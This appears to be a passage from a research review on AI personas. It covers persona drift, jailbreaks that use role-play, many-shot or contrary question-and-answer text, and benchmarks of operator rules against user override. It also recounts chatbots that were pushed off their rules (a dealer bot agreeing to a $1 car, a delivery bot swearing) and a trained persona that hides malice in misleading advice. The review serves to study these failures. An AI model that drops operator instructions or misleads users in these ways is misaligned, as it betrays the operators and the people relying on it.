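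A 60% reduction from starting rates between 65.3% and 88.5% would still leave between about 26% and 35% of attacks succeeding. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kinds of test they report, so the benefit could be smaller against new attacks. With capping, Qwen would still play the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is close to what someone would want from a trusted persona, since the character keeps the default persona's limits. But capping would presumably remove some of the voice or views of a character far from the assistant.

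### Whether the tether is loose

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their default persona. Their evidence supports this for the three models they studied, since a few sentences of role-play or a distressed user can move them a long way from that persona. But a model that returns to its default after a handful of practical questions has some lasting tendency toward it. Post-training seems to set which character the model plays when the context doesn't call for another, while leaving the context a great deal of influence.

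It is less clear whether this holds for current models. None of the three was a frontier model, and none reasoned step by step before answering (Qwen can, but the researchers turned that off). The newest models resist jailbreaks much better, partly because of other safeguards. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added several recent models to their coding study. Claude Opus 5 shifted the most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The difference between the two Claude models, which come from the same company and year, suggests that looseness of this kind is not a general result of post-training.

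The other weakness is that the measure relies on a single linear direction, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge probably misses part of what makes up the assistant. Ding and colleagues found that steering activations along one axis they tested didn't restore the assistant's original manner after a coding session, so a model's position on an axis can fail to match its behaviour. Fine-tuning can also change a model's character along other directions, which the measure wasn't built to detect.

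A threshold that marks drift from the default persona in English can't be used unchanged in a language such as Swahili. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for Qwen in each of 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains only part of the gap. In all 30 other languages, the default persona's average projection fell below the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English, so capping at that floor would alter ordinary replies even when the model hadn't drifted. The axes still have something in common, because steering along the English axis reduced harmful answers in the languages Yoo and colleagues tested.

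## Whether models act on a character's values or only speak in its voice

Researchers can tell from a model's activations that it has moved away from its default persona, but not whether it now chooses as the new character would. Several groups have studied these choices, mostly in fiction and simple games, where researchers can write down a character's values and give the model a decision to make. In these experiments, models adopted a character's voice and its stated opinions much more readily than its way of making choices.

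### Playing the villain

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 versions of leading models on Moral RolePlay, which has 200 fictional characters at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is at the highest level and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*, is at the lowest. The model received a description of the character and scene and instructions to perform as an expert actor, then continued the dialogue.

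| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first but needn't wish anyone harm. The difficulty therefore seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. That would make sense if the default assistant persona, whose job is to help people, still influenced the role-play. Vera, the ruthless negotiator, would count as an egoist.

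A judge model read each performance, listed every inconsistency with the character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. Yi and colleagues turned these deductions into a score:

S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·D_m + 0.15·T

D is the sum of the deductions, D_m is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip that talkative characters have. A character with ten turns and deductions of 4 and 3 would score 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6, about the average for villains. One more slip of severity 1 would lower the score by half a point, so the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is equivalent to little more than one extra minor slip per character, or about four fewer turns. The decline is modest, but it appeared in every model, and neither rewording the prompt nor letting models reason first removed it.

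Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, because the villain traits with the highest penalties included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which conflict with being helpful and honest. Their trait figures support this only weakly. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones, and the 23 loyal villains had a higher penalty (3.74) than the cruel ones (3.33). The researchers single out the Claude models for strong safety training, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Max played villains worst.

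In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 captured some of a villain's hostility but not the ambition behind it. The villain, Maeve, is a scheming queen who wants to get into a rival's tower, and in the original story she tries to seduce him. In Claude's version, she did little to get what she wanted. She called him an arrogant fool, he threatened to send her back in pieces, and she gave away valuable information for nothing. GLM-4.6, the model with the highest villain score, wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations.

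### Whether the judge prefers good characters

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 moral and 105 immoral characters played by five open-weight models. The immoral characters scored lower in every model. Human raters found the same pattern, which is good evidence that the gap isn't mainly due to safety-trained judge models marking villains down for being unpleasant. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

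The researchers also rewrote characters' values while keeping their personal details. Making moral characters immoral lowered two models' scores by 22.17 and 19.89 points on a storytelling test where the moral characters had averaged about 40. The reverse change raised scores by only 3.47 and 1.79 points.

Post-training seems to be partly responsible. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of reply that people prefer. Before this training, immoral characters scored 2.44 points lower than moral ones for faithfulness to the description, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Afterwards the gap was 9.66 points, mainly because the score for immoral characters had fallen from 13.44 to 7.01.

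To recover the lost villainy, Jun and colleagues ran the model in parallel on two descriptions of a character, the full one and one without its immoral parts, and exaggerated the difference:

z = z_full + α·(z_full − z_clean)

Here z_full and z_clean are the scores that the model gives each possible next token under the two descriptions, and α sets the strength of the effect. If the full description makes a lie slightly more likely than the cleaned one does, the method makes it more likely still. With α set to 1, faithfulness to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3 8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. A judge biased against villains should have lowered these scores. The immoral parts of the description evidently affected the models' predictions, but normally had too little influence on what they wrote.

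### Replaying a choice without the persona

A model might act the same way without its persona, so a faithfulness score doesn't show what the persona contributed. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying individual choices. They used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that the models hadn't memorised them. They stopped each story somewhat past the middle, wrote detailed personas for the main characters and had one model play all of them from there. Other models ran the surrounding world, but nothing directed the plot.

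Whenever a character faced a consequential choice, a judge model placed the action on a five-step scale of forcefulness:

- yield: give way or drop a plan
- hold: wait, watch or put off acting
- press: pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating
- oppose: openly refuse, accuse or make demands
- cross: use force, threats, coercion, theft, deception or rule-breaking

The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the step the character would most likely take. It could add a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported one. The researchers then removed the persona, which described the character's personality, values, goals and relationships, and replayed the same moment. The model still had the character's name, location, memories of events and the story so far.

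They also interviewed the characters at five points in each story to check that the model could still identify who it was playing. Of the 3,846 choices, the table covers the 2,824 made by characters that passed this check.

| Model | Action fitted the persona | Action without the persona also fitted it | Persona demonstrably changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
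| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

At about 75% of the choices, the model's action without the persona was already within the range the persona allowed, so the first column of figures alone does not show that the models had adopted their characters' values. The last column counts choices where the action fitted the persona and moved to a different step when the researchers removed the persona.

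Interview scores predicted these differences poorly. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and they typically didn't decline as the story went on. The rank correlation between a character's trait score and how often its persona changed its actions ranged from −0.22 to 0.09 across models. Because most scores were high, a correlation would have been hard to detect. However, in all six models, personas changed actions at least as often for characters who failed the interview check as for those who passed.

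### A ruthless character who chooses caution

The clearest case is Lady Isolde Varne, who owns a manor in one of the English stories. Two restorers have finished a job there and want to be paid and leave. Isolde's persona places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 played her, she affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for her traits each time. But at a point where the persona called for forceful action, she chose something more cautious. The model backed away in the same way when the persona was removed.

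The interview was easier than the decision because the model only had to restate the description of Isolde's values in its prompt, not let those values outweigh everything else in the scene. A ruthless person can have good reasons for caution, so the cautious act alone doesn't show that her values had no influence on the decision. The replay is stronger evidence that they had none, because the model made the same decision without any description of her ruthlessness.

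GPT-5.5 played the same woman differently. Its Isolde ordered her servant to keep the front door shut and put the restorers in separate rooms. When they refused to part, she kept them indoors, unpaid and under watch. This looks like plain coercion, so the persona doesn't always lead to caution. It is also unusual for GPT-5.5, which on average was the least likely of the six models to cross a line when a persona called for it. Each model played each story only once, and the two versions of the plot had diverged, so the contrast is weak evidence about the models in general.

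### When a persona calls for crossing a line

The next table groups the choices by the step that the persona called for and combines all six models.

| Step the persona called for | Share of choices | Taken with the persona | Taken without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

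Characters crossed a line 80% of the time when their personas called for it. The rate was 64% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 87% for the other models, so post-training did not stop these models from deceiving or threatening other characters within a story. Without the persona, characters still crossed the line 66% of the time, so the persona itself added 14 percentage points. This difference is small because the situation and earlier events were usually enough to produce the same behaviour.

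The comparison probably understates that contribution because the researchers removed the persona for only one decision and kept the preceding story, which the model had written with the persona in place. If Isolde has been threatening her guests for ten rounds, the model can infer her character from her own lines, much as it infers a speaker from examples in many-shot conditioning. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the 7–18% as a lower bound on how often the persona mattered. Their upper bound is much higher, at 80–86%, which is the share of actions that fitted the persona.

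A further experiment avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 replayed all 40 stories without seeing the personas, and a judge rated how eventful each story was and how close its central conflict was to a resolution. On seven-point scales, these versions scored 1.86 and 2.16 points below the author's continuation. Adding the personas reduced these gaps by 0.49 and 0.57 points, so they did affect the story but closed only about a quarter of the gap on each scale.

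Zhang and colleagues conclude that the underlying model limits how far a character will go. Without the persona, the models' actions were weaker than the persona called for in about one in six choices and stronger in one in ten. Only seven of the 240 stories played with personas ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas the authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 scripts. In one script, a secretary accepts a deal that saves her cousin, but with all six models she neither accepted nor refused it.

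Part of this caution may come from the experiment's instructions, which allowed the models to hesitate, wait or refuse and told them not to add drama for its own sake. The table also complicates the conclusion, because characters whose personas called for yielding or holding back did so less reliably than characters whose personas called for crossing a line. Yielding is the lowest step, so every failure to yield was a more forceful act. The models may therefore have tended towards ordinary persistence as well as caution. Errors by the judge would produce a similar pattern. Its agreement with human annotators on what a persona called for was only moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the annotators agreed with one another no better.

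A larger limitation for studying values is that the scale, by design, measures how forcefully a character acts and not why. Vera might put off talks with the boat's owner until Thursday evening to exploit his Friday deadline. A considerate buyer might suggest the same evening to give him time to think. Both would count as "press", the step that personas called for at more than half of the choices. A persona could therefore change a character's goals without changing its position on the scale, so the measured effect may miss some of the values a model adopts.

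### Stated beliefs and behaviour in role-play

Three experiments outside fiction also found a gap between what models say in a role and what they do, although they used older or smaller models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models an agreeable persona, and the models rated themselves much more agreeable on a personality questionnaire. The models then answered moral dilemmas, first on their own and again after seeing a user's opposing opinion. The persona had little consistent effect on how often they changed their answers. A persona with strong self-control also raised the models' self-ratings but didn't reliably change how many risks they took in a card game.

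The expected effects came from research on people. "Agreeable" describes a manner at least as much as a set of values, so a model could play an agreeable character well and still hold firm on a moral question, as an agreeable person may. *Teaching Values to Machines*, which assigned values instead, did find significant agreement with human behaviour. Model size may also matter. Without assigned personas, self-ratings were related to behaviour in the direction found in people about half the time in the smaller models Han and colleagues tested, as expected by chance, but 82% of the time in Qwen3 235B.

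Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount sent, then had each model play 50 different people. Often, a model's prediction of which people would send more only partly matched what it sent when playing them.

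The researchers next put these predictions into the role-play prompt. Reminding each Llama model of its own predictions brought its play closer to them, but the same reminder made Gemma's play less consistent. When the researchers altered the predictions slightly, keeping a correlation of 0.8 with the originals, the models' play correlated with the altered version at only −0.14 to 0.30. Each trait has few categories, so a single swap can change these correlations a lot. Still, the Llama results suggest that a description works best when it agrees with what the model already assumes, much like the overlap between persona and default in the story experiment.

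*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed simulated people about topics such as taxes and soft drinks, then paired them for conversations. Nine small models played these people, and a judge scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. For Gemma 3 12B, the model with detailed results, average agreement fell as expected, from 3.76 for pairs with identical views to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. But pairs scored about 4.8 when they shared a strong liking and only 2.6 when they shared a strong dislike. Among pairs with opposite views, those who had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most.

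Instructions to take a firm stance also slightly raised agreement between opponents, when they should have lowered it. Most of the nine models passed the two basic tests, but at most one passed each of the four detailed ones. Judging errors could partly explain the low scores for shared dislikes, if the judge confused agreeing with a partner with approving of the topic, but they wouldn't explain why the least persuadable simulated people gave way most. The models seem to have behaved more like the agreeable default assistant than like the people they had described in the survey.

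### Why attacks succeed with badly played villains

Persona attacks have produced harmful answers in up to 88.5% of attempts, while other experiments found that models play villains poorly and that personas have small effects. These results can be consistent because the experiments measure different things. The judge in an attack experiment checks whether a single answer contains harmful content, whereas the judge in Moral RolePlay looks for every departure from the character over a whole scene. A model that played a propagandist as crudely as Claude played Maeve would be acting poorly, but its rant could still count as a harmful answer.

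Harmful text and faithful acting can each occur without the other. Some of Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts contained no persona text and still drew mostly harmful answers. Jun and colleagues more than doubled Qwen3 8B's faithfulness to immoral characters, but a safety classifier flagged only 0.69% of those characters' lines, up from 0.30%. A villain who lies to another character usually gives the reader nothing dangerous. However, these scenes had no malicious user, and the researchers warn that someone could steer a more convincing villain towards real harm.

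The baselines also differ. In an attack experiment, removing the persona prompt leaves an assistant answering a bare question, which rarely produces a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed a persona, the model was still playing a character in the middle of a story. Their experiment measured only the effect of the character description, whereas an attack experiment also measures the effect of taking the model out of its assistant role. Much of an attack's success may come from leaving that role, with the particular character's values adding less. That would fit the finding that models in a role-play still detect that a request is harmful but don't refuse it.

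This also affects how to test a persona installed for good reasons. If the persona is a careful, trusted researcher, it would probably make the same choice as the default assistant even more often than these fictional characters did, so good conduct in that role is weak evidence that the model has adopted the researcher's values. A better test would use decisions on which the researcher and the default assistant differ. For example, a user might want a promising result quickly, while the researcher would hold it back until a colleague had repeated the experiment. If the model describes that policy perfectly in an interview but then sends the result, it has learned to talk like the researcher without adopting the researcher's values.

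## Replacing a helpful persona that was set by a prompt

Many useful personas are just a paragraph of instructions. A parcel company can use a system prompt to turn a model into its customer-service agent, and a school can use one to create a tutor that asks questions instead of giving answers. A research group might prompt a model to act as a cautious statistician and review the group's results.

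A persona's helpfulness doesn't protect it from being replaced. Suppose a pupil pastes a description of Vera, the ruthless negotiator, into a conversation with the tutor. The context now contains two character descriptions, and both are evidence about who is speaking. The tutor's description may have less influence because it came first. In the many-shot experiments, a refusal had far more effect at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. The pupil can also keep sending messages, while the school wrote its prompt once. The default assistant persona, which post-training reinforces, can also replace either character.

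### Ranking the operator above the user

Developers use training to give the operator's text an advantage. Markers in the input show whether a message came from the operator, the user or a tool, and the model learns to put the operator's instructions first when they conflict with the user's. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write it as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses:

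B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any response satisfies both, and otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

The model should consider each source of instructions in order of authority and keep only the responses that source allows, unless none would remain. Suppose a school's prompt forbids giving final answers. If a pupil asks for a reply in French, the model should use French, because some responses satisfy both the school and the pupil. If the pupil asks for the final answer, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the request.

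The rule applies only when instructions conflict, so it protects a persona only against requests that the prompt excludes. The prompt "you are a friendly assistant for a car dealer" doesn't conflict with a request for computer code. A model could write the code, and so behave like the generic assistant, without breaking the hierarchy.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple operator rules, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote user messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, and revised them based on its replies. Short programs graded the results. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) gives a good reason not to use judge models for this grading. It reports that they tend to prefer answers that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On one set of examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer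 who rewarded a model based on their verdicts could teach it to put the user above the system prompt.

In general conversations, the training raised the rate at which GPT-5 Mini followed the system prompt over the user from 84% to 95%. In the test closest to a benign persona, the model acted as a tutor whose system prompt contained the answer to a maths question, and the user tried to extract it. The model withheld the answer 96% of the time before training and 99% afterwards.

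Persistent human testers succeeded more often than those figures suggest. Guo and colleagues paid testers bounties for making the model break the simple rules, and the testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. Only 1.5% of individual attempts on the original model worked, but the testers averaged 33 attempts per task, so a persona that withstands almost every message can still fail against a persistent user.

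### How well the ranking holds

*IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, reports the broadest recent measurement. Each system prompt contains a persona or business setting and a rule, and the user asks for something that would break the rule. Across 32 model configurations, the models kept the operator's rules 84.6% of the time. The table gives results for six configurations. Its last two columns cover direct requests to break a rule, one with the rule stated plainly and the other with added text that tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.

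| Model | All rules | Rules on topic and attitude | Plain wording | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 97.7% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 89.0% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 72.6% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 93.8% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

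Rules on topic and attitude matter most for a service agent, and models followed them well, staying on permitted topics 97.1% of the time and obeying bans on disparagement 96.4% of the time. The choice of model makes a large difference, and so does the wording, which the operator can change for free. However, each test had only one user message, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens after repeated attempts. It also tests rules separately, and a model could obey all of a school's rules but still be a dull, unhelpful tutor.

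Smaller models may not prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between system prompt and user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama 3.1 8B complied with the system prompt in only 13.2% of conflicts, although its activations indicated which instruction it would follow. Steering those activations raised the figure to 53.0%. The steering test covered four conflicts, and the benchmark's rules concern formatting, wording and style. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size. Experiments that replace a persona in a small open-weight model may therefore exaggerate how easily the same attack would work on a leading model.

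### Two chatbots that misbehaved in public

In December 2023, visitors to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website found that its chatbot would do more than discuss cars. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how Chris White, a musician and software engineer, asked it for a Python script and got one. VentureBeat reported that another user had the bot call every reply a legally binding offer and then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195, though the agreement was not binding.

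The following month, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, couldn't get the delivery company DPD's chatbot to put him through to a person. According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), he asked it for other things instead, and it told him a joke, wrote a poem about its own uselessness and swore at him. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the service.

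Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that Beauchamp had asked DPD's bot to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, so it was following a writing request when it insulted the company. When it agreed to swear, it promised to be "as helpful as possible, even if it means swearing". That sounds like the default assistant's eagerness to please, without the company's restrictions, rather than a villain's persona. The dealer's bot was also acting as a general-purpose assistant when it wrote Python.

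Incidents like these show that a commercial chatbot could fail in a particular way, but not how often, because people are more likely to post screenshots of a chatbot swearing than of one politely declining. Fullpath, which made the dealer's bot, counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack it that weekend, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. If ten of them had worked, the success rate would have been about 0.3%. Fullpath said it had thwarted every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the screenshots unless it meant attempts to obtain the dealer's data. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the bot often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars.

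A single incident is also poor evidence about causes. In early 2026, Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its mother. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) explains that the remarks were apparently scripts that someone had written years earlier, although they looked like a persona out of control. It isn't clear whether the dealer's bot broke a rule or its system prompt lacked one. DPD's bot did say that it wasn't allowed to swear, which suggests that it had a rule against swearing.

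Both incidents happened before OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. But similar cases still occur. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that a user got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. In March 2026, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* described the restaurant chain's agent answering coding questions.

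### Reversing a personality through the context

In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of deliberately replacing a model's persona. They used system prompts to give eight models a personality defined by psychology's "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then added a user message containing questions and answers that implied the opposite personality, and gave the models a personality test. Unlike many-shot jailbreaking, this method didn't use invented earlier assistant replies.

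They scored the attack by how far it moved the targeted traits:

score = 100/(4k) · Σ max(0, d·(after − before))

Here k is the number of targeted traits, and d is +1 for a trait the attacker wants to raise and −1 for one the attacker wants to lower. Trait ratings run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible change is 4. If an attack lowers agreeableness from 4.6 to 1.4, the score for that trait is 80%.

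On one standard questionnaire, the attack scored 95.6% against DeepSeek-V3, 89.9% against GPT-4o and 82.3% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored lowest, at 45.0%, against ChatHaruhi, a model fine-tuned to play fixed characters. Unrelated filler never scored much above 7% on any questionnaire, so the content of the added text mattered, not just its length.

Judging by these numbers, the attack almost completely reversed the operator's persona, but it had nearly the same form as the test, so the models may only have learned to reverse their questionnaire answers. The researchers also tested four of the models in tutoring, customer-support and mental-health scenarios, where scores reached only about 30%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 were more vulnerable than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human raters and a judge model largely agreed on these results. As with fictional characters, questionnaire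 answers changed much more than behavior did, though a 30% shift could still matter to someone in distress.

The attack also changed traits it didn't target. When Sandhan and colleagues manipulated extraversion, openness changed with it. The correlation between the two was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in people. The models may have been switching from one broad type of character to another, although a general tendency to reverse answers would have a similar effect.

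Of the several defences Sandhan and colleagues tried, warnings against manipulation worked best, but they failed once the attack contained enough examples. Adding examples consistent with the original persona only delayed the change in persona. The models tested are now fairly old, and the personas only described traits and included no rule that a user's request would clearly break. The study shows how weak a description alone can be, but it doesn't test how well a current model would keep a persona backed by firm instructions.

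### Fading without an attacker

A persona can also weaken when nobody is trying to replace it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the opening prompt as the conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-word prompt would receive half of it in a 400-word conversation and 1% in a 20,000-word one. Real attention is uneven, but the prompt still competes with more text as the conversation grows.

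Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested newer models, and the fictional characters these models played still faded towards the default over more than 100 rounds. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a persona. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the models always had access to the system prompt. In the story experiments by Zhang and colleagues, characters stayed recognisable throughout, perhaps because everything in the context was about them.

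Few customers will see a persona fade this far, because the dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A chatbot tutor that keeps one conversation going all term is more likely to lose its persona than a service agent that answers three questions about a parcel.

Long coding sessions don't follow the same pattern. Ding and colleagues measured how far models moved from the default assistant's manner, not whether they lost a persona that an operator had added. In their larger set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly instead of growing. It also persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary to save space.

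A short exchange of about 78 tokens, reminding the model how to behave, restored the default manner in nearly all the models. The reminder stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the test questions were about its preferences, so the result may show only that models follow a recent instruction. That may still be enough for an operator. Fraile Navarro's agent stayed in character when the software sent Paul's description on every turn. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust, though it did little for the model they had already trained to follow the hierarchy.

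### Which loss is more common and whether it matters

None of these studies counts both how often a deployed product's persona gives way to the generic assistant and how often a hostile character replaces it. The first is probably more common, because ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans can cause it, while a hostile character usually appears only when someone tries to bring it out. Even the people who set out to embarrass the car dealer's bot mostly got it to do things the default assistant would do for anyone.

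Whether returning to the default does harm depends on how the persona differed from it. A model becomes safer when it drops a character that is less safe than the default, such as the vampire Lestat, but when it drops a stricter persona, it loses that persona's restrictions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is meant to teach by asking questions but gradually starts explaining the answers. The explanations may be correct, but the pupil no longer has to work anything out. A pharmacy's agent that should pass all questions about doses to a pharmacist might also start answering them itself. A test for harmful responses would probably miss both failures, because the default assistant routinely gives such answers.

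Users are also less likely to notice when a persona reverts to the default assistant. A customer can tell when a delivery company's chatbot swears, but a good service agent and the default assistant sound much alike. If the research group's statistician persona reverts, the model may write an equally courteous and well-informed review of a result that the statistician would have rejected, and the group would take this as the statistician's approval. This seems the greater danger for a persona that people rely on for its judgement, unless a user has a lot to gain from corrupting it.

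## Replacing a character that was trained into the model

A school that doesn't trust a prompt to keep the model in character as a tutor could train the character into the model instead. That alone wouldn't make the character permanent, since role-play prompts can displace the default assistant persona, which is also a trained character. Researchers have tested trained characters by telling the model to stop playing the character, by asking it to play a different one, and by training it further.

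### Telling a trained character to drop the act

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version of the character training that companies such as Anthropic use to shape their assistants. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some personas were mainly styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Others had definite values. These included a loving persona, one devoted to human flourishing, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

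About ten first-person sentences described each character. In the first stage, called distillation, a larger model played the character from this description, and the small model was trained to prefer those replies to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, then was trained on this text. This added details that the description had left out.

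To test whether the personas would break, the researchers took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to stop role-playing and answer as the model's real self. A classifier then tried to identify which of the 11 personas had written each response, which would fail if the model had gone back to sounding like a generic assistant. Personas set by a system prompt broke most easily. Those created by activation steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but badly in Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average, and the full training worked better than distillation alone.

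These instructions may be a weaker test of the trained models than they seem. A model that has a persona only in its prompt can return to its default character when someone asks for its real self. For a trained model, the new persona may be the default, so staying in character is a reasonable way to obey. The test therefore shows more about which character the model treats as its own, which is what Maiya and colleagues wanted to find out, than about how strongly it resists a change.

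In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user asked to hear more, so the context now contained an example of the default assistant persona. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it names a persona with what share of that persona's responses it finds, and is 1 at best.

| Model | Distillation only | Full character training |
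|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The models mostly kept their trained characters after one reply in another voice. Many-shot attacks use dozens or hundreds of such replies, and nobody has tested that many on these models.

The classifier also detects manner, which may be a poor guide to a model's values under pressure. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and all the trained versions that the paper quotes declined to help, differing only in how they put it. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. The instructions also only told the model to be itself, and didn't offer it another character to play. A tutor that passed this test might still be replaced by Vera if a user pasted in a description of that character.

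There is some evidence that the training changed more than the models' manner. The misaligned persona's description called for plausible but misleading information. After training on that persona, Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, even without a role-play prompt. Training on subtly wrong answers could also have caused this drop by damaging the model's knowledge. Qwen's score on the same test hardly changed, but its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. That pattern is more consistent with a model giving misleading answers than with one that has forgotten facts.

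### The same safe role, prompted and trained

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, compared a prompted and a trained version of one benign character. The character was a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task. Writing as this person, a large model answered 609 questions from personality and values questionnaires, along with everyday scenarios based on those questions. It also refused 240 harmful requests in the character's voice. The researchers fine-tuned small models on all these responses, a method they call safe-role internalisation.

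The most useful results are for LRC-4B, a small model whose makers trained it to imitate an assistant. The first column averages attack success over five sets of harmful requests, some with jailbreaks. The second column covers three of those sets, with the attacker also writing the opening words of the model's answer so that the model seemed to have already agreed.

| Version of LRC-4B | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks with a forced opening that succeeded |
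|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.19% | 24.72% |
| Safe role in the system prompt | 33.03% | 16.71% |
| Trained on refusals, with no role | 22.20% | 12.72% |
| Trained on the safe role | 18.83% | 4.98% |

The trained role did much better than the prompted one, but its training also included 240 refusals that the prompted version never saw. Training on refusals of the same requests in a neutral voice, with ordinary conversations in place of the role, lowered the figure in the first column from 33.03% to 22.20%, most of the reduction achieved with the trained role. The role itself may have contributed only the remaining three points or so.

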